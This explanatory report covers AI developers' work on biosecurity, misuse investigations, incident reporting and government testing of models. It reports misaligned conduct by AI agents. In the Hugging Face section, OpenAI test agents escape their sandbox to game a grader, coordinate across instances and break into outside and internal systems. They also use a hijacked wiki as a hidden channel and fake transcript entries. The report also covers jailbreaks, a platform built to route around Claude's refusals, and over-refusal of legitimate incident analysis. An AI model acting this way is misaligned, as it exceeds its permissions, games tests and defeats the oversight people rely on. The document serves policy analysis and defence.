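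If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, cases multiply about elevenfold in eleven days. However, a faster laboratory won't be enough by itself. The three days begin when someone collects the sample, and a virus has to infect enough people to show up in sewage before the system can detect it. SecureBio still has to test whether its system misses whole classes of virus. Officials also need to be willing to act on an early and uncertain warning. In *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists judges the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

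### Respirators and cleaner air

A reusable respirator has a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters. A nurse can clean and reuse one for months, so a hospital needs far fewer of them than disposable masks. Each costs only tens of dollars. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted respirator cuts the contaminants the wearer breathes in by a factor of ten. In an outbreak, the benefit would be smaller if people wore them badly or took them off to talk. Of all the layers of defence, respirators are the quickest to put in place, since factories already make them and a government only has to buy them, store them and train people to use them. Anthropic wants stockpiles for essential workers and enough spare manufacturing capacity to increase production quickly in an emergency.

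Buildings can protect people who aren't wearing protective equipment. Ventilation replaces the air in a room and filters clean it, but refitting thousands of schools and hospitals would take years. Far-UVC lamps may be easier to add. They emit ultraviolet light, usually at 222 nanometres, that inactivates airborne germs. Dead skin cells absorb this light before it reaches living tissue, so people can stay in the room.

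According to Longterm Wiki, a June 2025 study by Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes these lamps, estimated their benefits at 10 to 290 times their cost, depending on the setting. But Blueprint was also offering up to $1 million in grants to measure how well the lamps work against viruses in exhaled air. Until researchers have those measurements, the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about effectiveness.

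### How much protection is enough

Imperfect protection can end an outbreak. Suppose each case infects three others on average, and protective measures together cut transmission by 70%. Each case then infects 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. A thousand cases lead to 900 in the next round of infection, 810 in the one after that and about 350 in the tenth. By the time the outbreak ends, about 10,000 people have caught the disease, including the first thousand. With no protection, the tenth round alone would have 59 million cases, assuming enough people remained to infect.

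| Cut in transmission | People each case infects | Cases in the tenth round, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| 60% | 1.2 | about 6,200 |
| 70% | 0.9 | about 350 |

In this example, a cut of two-thirds would hold the outbreak steady, so falling slightly short of 70% could make it grow. The example assumes that the 70% is an average over every place where people infect each other, that people keep the protection up for months, and that the pathogen doesn't become more contagious. It also ignores immunity, which would slow the spread in every row. If each case infected six others instead of three, a 70% cut would reduce that to 1.8, and the outbreak would still grow quickly.

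Giving respirators only to essential workers wouldn't come close to the target. If those workers accounted for a fifth of all transmission and respirators prevented 90% of that, total transmission would fall by only 18%, and each case would still infect about 2.5 others. The stockpile's main purpose is to keep hospitals, power and water running. Combining partial measures could reduce transmission much further. If masks prevent 40% of infections and cleaner air prevents half of the remainder, together they prevent 70%.

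### Vaccines and drugs in time

A vaccine can end an outbreak without people having to wear masks for years, but it arrives late. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast. Design took a small part of that time, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. Using AI to design vaccines faster will therefore save little time unless governments also shorten the other steps.

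Anthropic recommends some of those steps, including factories that can switch to a new vaccine, stocks of the ingredients, and plans for clinical trials drawn up in advance. It also wants more research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, because doctors could start using them before anyone had fully identified a new one. Factories take years to build, but the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) records the opening of a Moderna plant at Harwell. The plant makes mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus.

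OpenAI mostly contributes access to its models. In May it began giving vetted developers and American government partners access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, under a programme described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Its plan from the following month, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), promises help with vaccines and drugs, early warning, diagnostics and emergency planning, and mentions respirators and clean air as areas where AI may help. OpenAI says people should judge the work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective treatments. That is the right standard, but the plan gives no targets or dates for those results.

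### What developers have paid for

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants across its four areas of work, including biology. It promised to publish details soon, but on October 1 the latest resilience item on its home page was still Zaremba's essay, which lists neither the recipients nor biology's share. SecureBio says the foundation granted it $17.2 million for its early-warning work. If that grant is part of the June total, biology's share is about an eighth or more.

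The money matters to SecureBio because it is five times the $3.43 million that the same sequencing programme received in February 2025, according to Good Ventures' list of biosecurity grants. It also makes the relationship awkward, since SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological danger before release. SecureBio says the testing team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant places no limits on what it can publish. These precautions are sensible, but they can't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a large donor. NTI has a smaller version of the same problem. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists it among the recipients of OpenAI's August policy grants, but its argument for screening concerns DNA suppliers, so OpenAI has little to gain from it.

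In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to find new threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' contributions aren't cash. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may provide access to its models. The lab had no director, site or start date when the government announced it.

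| Source of support | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million | Grant to SecureBio for faster detection |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Resilience grants in four areas |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits for the UK lab |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support for the UK lab |
| UK government | £100 million | Funding for the same lab |
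| UK government | £1 billion | Network of National Biosecurity Centres |

The last figure comes from the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Even if the Foundation had spent all of its $130 million on biology, that would be about a tenth of what the UK, a medium-sized country, has committed to one set of laboratories. Credits are also worth less to public health than the same amount in cash, because they can't buy respirators or pay nurses. The Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in the coming years, but that covers both resilience and research on curing diseases. Spending on new cancer drugs would do little to stop an outbreak.

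### Old proposals with a new sponsor

Critics can fairly say that developers are repackaging old public health proposals. DNA screening software is about twenty years old. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving began working on biosecurity five years before Covid-19, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, and its grantees already work on respirators, sequencing and far-UVC. Anthropic itself says these "are not new policy areas" and that it wants to build on existing work.

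Anthropic's list of thirteen biological measures is close to what independent experts recommend. Like Anthropic's list, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers prevention, detection, tracing an attack to its source, and response. It also separately addresses two subjects missing from Anthropic's list, the control of biological data and of specialised biological AI tools. Anthropic's proposed obligations on developers wouldn't fill that gap, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, and many makers of such tools are far smaller.

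Experts also differ over what should come first. Gronvall regards DNA screening as only one of many tools and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* placed sequencing, ultraviolet light, and adaptable vaccines and drugs outside the funder's current priorities, though the funder would still consider them. Anthropic gives no costs or ranking for its thirteen measures, so its list would be of little help to a health minister with money for only three.

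Anthropic answers the charge of repackaging by saying that the measures also protect people from natural outbreaks. This is a good argument for surveillance, respirators, clean air and vaccines. It doesn't work for DNA screening or tracing attackers, because natural outbreaks involve neither DNA orders nor attackers, so those measures have to be justified by the threat of deliberate misuse or dangerous research. The broad benefits also haven't persuaded governments to pay for enough preparation in the past, partly because interest fades between outbreaks. Anthropic's proposal for binding reviews after each major biological incident, with legal deadlines for fixing what went wrong, would help with this. However, the reviews would start only after an incident, when stockpiles should already be in place.

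## Detecting misuse and responding to incidents

A developer can sometimes identify an attacker, because people who get past its safeguards may leave records of what they asked its models to do. Vaccines and patches limit the harm an attacker can do, but they don't reveal who the attacker is.

### How developers find misuse

Misuse often looks harmless in a single conversation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes a case the company discovered in April. A Chinese app studio was using Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps, where at least 25,000 real people chatted with more than 4,700 invented ones in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but anyone who read only one exchange would have taken it for ordinary role play.

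Investigators look for links between accounts, such as shared servers, identical instructions, or logins through the same proxy (an intermediary computer that hides a user's location). Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one French advertising agency because they ran on the same infrastructure. Other investigations start with a request blocked by a classifier or with an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

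All of this depends on records, but some customers pay for zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital has good reason to want this, since its requests may contain patient information. But people can use these agreements to hide misuse. Anthropic found a platform using one to serve virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Records also don't help if nobody reviews them, as Anthropic learned from the gap in its contractor platforms.

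Stolen API keys make attackers hard to identify, because the requests appear to come from the keys' legitimate owners. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Resellers make identification even harder. Anthropic found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one account, and they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

### What a developer does next

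The developer usually starts by closing the account. This immediately stops the attacker from using it, but it also alerts the attacker, and investigators can no longer see what the attacker is doing. If a gang is copying a hospital's records, another day of watching might identify its members, but the gang would copy more records. Closing the account is usually the better choice when someone is being harmed.

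Investigators then preserve the evidence, ideally before anyone wipes or rebuilds the affected machines. They tell the victims, who need to change passwords and find out what was taken. They also tell the authorities, who have powers a company doesn't, such as making arrests. Other developers need a warning too, because a banned user can switch to another company's model. The dating-app studio was already using other companies' models to edit images and suggest replies, so Anthropic sent those companies the details.

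Developers publish their findings about an incident last, because publishing too early can tip off attackers whom investigators are still following. The most useful part for defenders is often a list of technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which a hospital can search for in its own logs.

### Anthropic's cyber cases

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic assesses uplift by how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. Unlike a laboratory trial, this assessment has no control group, so it depends on an investigator's judgement about what the attackers could have done without AI.

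One operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This takes away much of the time defenders normally gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools.

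Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. In another attack, they used one stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attack on a supplier can therefore expose a hospital's records before staff at either organisation have read the first alert.

The political hacker with the stolen keys seems to have worked alone. They targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, got into at least 14, and built a search engine to look up people associated with a political movement. A separate group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

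Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases do show that one person can now run a campaign that used to need a team. They don't show that AI autonomy makes attacks more damaging, and Anthropic is careful not to claim that. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

### Five biological cases

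In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed dual-use research aimed to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and was to take place at a military research institute. The request led Anthropic to a platform for virologists. After Anthropic's ban, the platform's operator returned within days and changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

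The other four cases were no easier to judge:

- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help.
- A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
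- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated purpose was new medicines, but some of the molecules cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. It still banned their accounts. It didn't need to determine what the research was for, because the users had hidden their locations to get around its regional restrictions. Those restrictions are clear, but breaking them is a poor measure of how dangerous the work is. If a scientist had done the same work openly in a permitted country, Anthropic would have had to decide based on the biology alone.

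The bans also stopped Anthropic's help more reliably than the research itself. The chikungunya project continued, and Claude later helped edit its results. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science. A blanket ban on such users therefore blocks much harmless work to prevent a small amount that might be dangerous.

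WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to companies making such judgements for society without democratic oversight. Anthropic would prefer to offer help with advanced biology only to vetted users whose data it can retain. This would give the company better evidence but wouldn't answer Thickstun's objection.

### What threat reports leave out

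OpenAI has published similar case studies since February 2024, many of them about influence campaigns, scams and hacking. Google has a wider range of evidence because it also has a security business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. In November 2025 it described malicious software that queried a language model while running on victims' machines. Russian state hackers had used one such program, which relied on another company's open-weight model, so a developer that examined only its own accounts would have missed it.

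Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, it was the first company to publicly share evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. Its competitors may have had such cases without disclosing them.

These reports contain only what investigators found and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and not typical misuse, so their number is a poor measure of how common misuse is. If next year's report has twice as many cases, attackers may have become more active or Anthropic may have become better at catching them. Reported attacks have risen since September, but nobody can tell from a developer's report how many involved its models.

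Better safeguards can even make the picture less complete. When the virology platform sent its riskiest requests elsewhere, Anthropic could no longer see them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Although nobody had told the agents running on these models to attack a real company, they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models.

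*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 joined the attack. Others saw the plan and refused, some because they recognised it as unethical.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they had already worked out what answer to submit. But they wrongly believed the automated marker would also check how they had found it, so they searched Hugging Face for information about the marking. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the attack did not improve their scores.

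The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or data.

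The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test, which they allow to continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes a compromised system offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
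| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face until its staff cut them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

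In its technical report, OpenAI describes its discovery a little differently from California's complaint. By its account, OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face from that company's announcement, but didn't suspect its own models until staff following up the July 19 alert found credentials stolen from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the attackers did but not which model they used. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning in its records, but it wasn't running its monitors on that test.

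Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, they refused because the attack commands looked like a request for help with hacking. It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an attack. A hospital probably can't run such a model itself, so it would need a security firm that already has vetted access.

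### What OpenAI changed and what it left out

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and paused some training. It isolated its test environments more strictly and gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models for defence. It also now requires automated monitoring of capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

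The 30-minute rule may be the most important change. It requires staff who are unsure to stop the test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had an alert and had connected it to the right test, but saw no need to stop the test. More alerts wouldn't have helped if staff had kept making the same decision.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but this incident is an easy test because OpenAI had used what it learned from it to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour. The next incident may look different. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked entries, though only on a small scale.

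The outside investigation was useful but narrow. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also limited them to events between June 26 and July 13 and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs, so they couldn't say why the warnings in May hadn't led to action.

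OpenAI also hadn't disclosed that its agents had taken over an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers that spring and used it to exchange messages. Researchers revealed this on September 4, after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks. On September 5 the company admitted the omission and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

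The wiki episode did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it showed that agents had used an outside website to communicate well before July. Leaving the episode out made the July attack look more isolated than it was. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on September 9, demanding answers within about two weeks and arguing for mandatory independent audits. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests.

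### Help during an attack, and rehearsals

Developers can also help respond to attacks they had no connection to. After the August 2026 attacks on American water systems, OpenAI made utilities and states a $1 million offer that included free model credits, vetted access and technical assistance. During an attack, though, a utility first needs people who can isolate the damaged machines and run the pumps by hand.

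Axios reported on October 9 that OpenAI and Anthropic have also rehearsed the aftermath of a major attack. Such exercises test whether people know whom to call and who can order a shutdown. A decision of this kind went wrong at OpenAI in June. The exercises are most useful if they include the people who would have to act in a real emergency, including those at utilities and hospitals.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

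Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines differ, and so does what counts.

| Place | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 72 hours | Incidents under the same definition |
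| European Union (AI Act) | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets more specific deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days to report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

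California's reporting deadline didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as an injury, a death or enormous financial damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether an incident meets nearly any of the conditions in this fourth category.

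New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because the state uses the same definition. The European code comes closer to covering the incident, since it names cybersecurity breaches. But the model that caused most of the damage was never on the European market, so OpenAI could have argued that the code didn't apply.

Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover unreleased models and to require developers to report unexpected dangerous abilities or security failures before anyone is hurt. To keep this manageable, a developer could send a short notice first and the details once it has contained the problem. This is a sensible compromise, because in the first days of an investigation a company often doesn't know what happened. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

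Even under a stronger law, other potential victims might not learn of an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records act, as the text published by Counsel Stack shows. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report and keeps dangerous details from attackers. But a hospital that uses the same vulnerable software would learn of the danger only if the developer or the state decided to tell it.

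## Helping governments adapt

A government can pass a warning on to hospitals only if it has heard about the danger and employs people who understand it. Developers can help governments prepare in four ways, but each also requires something from the government.

| Kind of help | What the developer provides | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | News of a new ability before release, with enough detail to act on | An office with the authority to respond |
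| Access for testers | The model, its safeguards, and staff who can answer questions | Its own specialists, computers and tests |
| Tools and training | Products and teaching suited to public work | Staff time, and records of how officials use AI |
| Advice on law | Evidence about what models can do and which rules would work | Advisers who don't depend on the industry |

In June 2026, Anthropic gave the American government early warning of its newest model and access to test it. The government still forced the model offline three days after its release.

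### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and nobody objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AISI helped test the safeguards before the launch.

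| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11, night | Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, tells officials that its researchers got past Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models |
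| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

SecureBio's shorter account, in which Anthropic had 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, seems to combine the phone call with the letter that followed it.

A ban on foreigners amounted to a complete shutdown because of the "deemed export" rule. The government treats giving a model to a foreign national as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States (Fortune, June 18, 2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. When Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that was the goal, according to an official's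 account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order. Fortune (2026) reported on June 14 that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and no specific details of their concern. Both accounts could be accurate if officials demanded a fix without explaining what needed fixing.

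They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that older models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

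The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. The company ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. An official said the government did its own tests, but none of these accounts includes the results. Anthropic was not entirely forthcoming either. Its June 12 statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, not the exploit code.

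The shutdown also hurt defenders. Vetted American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners were still waiting for it in July. When Fable returned, its new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

### What a procedure would have settled

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for AI models. The administration then used export law to much the same effect as a licensing requirement. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI also had to negotiate, and DW reports that the government asked it to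 limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Neither company could look up how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, how long a developer had to fix it, or where to appeal. Anthropic's early warnings didn't help much either, because nobody had agreed what the government should do when it received them. Officials who heard about the release and said nothing may not have meant to approve it.

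Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared scale would let companies and officials describe jailbreaks in the same terms, but only a law or a published rule can set the score at which a government may withdraw a model.

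### Who tests models for governments

The main American testing body is CAISI, in the Commerce Department. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since updated both, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for tests before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies take part voluntarily, as they do with AISI.

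Government testing affected the outcome of the Fable dispute. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the jailbreak, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told them that the changes weren't good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards needed so much work.

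A public report from CAISI could have settled this, but officials had told it to stop issuing such reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the administration carried out the June executive order. CAISI still wasn't publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The public therefore knows what CAISI thought of Fable only from Anthropic and an unnamed official, and neither is neutral.

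CAISI is also small and unstable. It has about 30 staff, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and the Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned within months. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head. The White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

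Some officials would rather give the work to the NSA, which already helps CAISI. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but its secrecy rules would make it harder to share results with the hospitals and utilities that need them. More money alone wouldn't solve CAISI's problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration can change them at will.

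The rules for testing are also secret. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the text. There is good reason to keep individual test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of who must be told about a dangerous result.

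### Tools and training for public bodies

Developers also help governments use AI themselves, though this help is harder to separate from sales. In April OpenAI promised to open its vetted cybersecurity programme to all levels of government, including public health systems and emergency managers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported. A health agency that uses OpenAI's model to find a flaw in its network is safer as a result, and is also a likely customer for OpenAI.

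Techzine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was considering supplying AI for NATO's unclassified networks, but the work had not gone beyond talks. Altman had first suggested that all of NATO's networks were involved, but a spokesperson said he had misspoken. Such a deal might make NATO staff more efficient, but it would do little to prepare member states for biological or cyber misuse unless it included training for that purpose.

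OpenAI's offer to the bodies that oversee national security is more unusual. An intelligence agency might use a model to help decide whom to investigate. To find out why one person was near the top of the list, an inspector would need to see the data and instructions the model received, the tools it used and the answer it gave the official. An agency may make thousands of such decisions in a day, too many for a small team to check by hand.

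OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published in August, promises $5 million over a year in training, technical support and credits. OpenAI will also help test tools that let inspectors examine the records behind decisions made with AI. Oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible".

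These are sensible conditions, since OpenAI also sells AI to the agencies that the inspectors oversee. But part of the $5 million is credit for OpenAI's products, and inspectors who learn on them may come to rely on a company whose models they have to examine. OpenAI hasn't said which bodies will take part. It wants people to judge the programme by whether inspectors can do their jobs better, but that will be hard for the public because only authorised officials will see the findings.

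### Finding where a country is unprepared

Free tools and training don't help much if they address the wrong weakness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adapts methods from disaster planning to look for a country's weak points. It uses indicators to measure the country's vulnerability (how easily something could harm it), coping capacity (how well it could respond with what it already has) and adaptive capacity (how well it could change to reduce future harm). Because countries differ on these measures, the same model can be more dangerous in one country than in another.

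Take an invented country with 100 hospitals that is worried about AI-assisted ransomware. It might collect these figures:

- **Vulnerability:** 70 hospitals depend on software that its maker no longer repairs.
- **Coping capacity:** 60 hospitals have backups they have tested, and the national response team can help five hospitals at once.
- **Adaptive capacity:** the health ministry can order hospitals to replace old software but has no money to pay for it.

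If an attack hits 20 typical hospitals, about 12 can restore their records from backups. The response team can help five of the other eight, which leaves three with no backups and no help. Giving the country a better AI model for finding software flaws would do little about this, because nobody is repairing the software in most of its hospitals. Backups for the 40 hospitals that lack them would help sooner, and the ministry could replace the old software over several years.

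National figures can also be misleading. If the 40 hospitals without backups were all in one region, an attack there would be much worse than the national figure would lead one to expect. A hospital may also report that its backup has been tested when the last test was three years ago, so a government should check some of its indicators with unannounced drills.

### What the companies ask of lawmakers

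In June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for binding US rules. The obligations in Anthropic's proposal would apply only to large companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. They would have to test for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months, and certify each year that they had followed their own rules. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

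Anthropic also wants each company to engage an outside evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view of the danger. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Amodei bases this approach on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

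Anthropic is less definite about how the government would stop a dangerous model, and offers several options. In one, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Under that rule, Amazon's report alone wouldn't have been enough to take Fable offline. The rule would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could delay the response to a real emergency.

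OpenAI wants mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release, but doesn't want regulators to decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). A company could therefore still release a model after a test found a serious danger. Mandatory testing would still be an improvement on voluntary testing, mainly because a company that ignored an official warning would find it hard to claim afterwards that it hadn't known about the danger.

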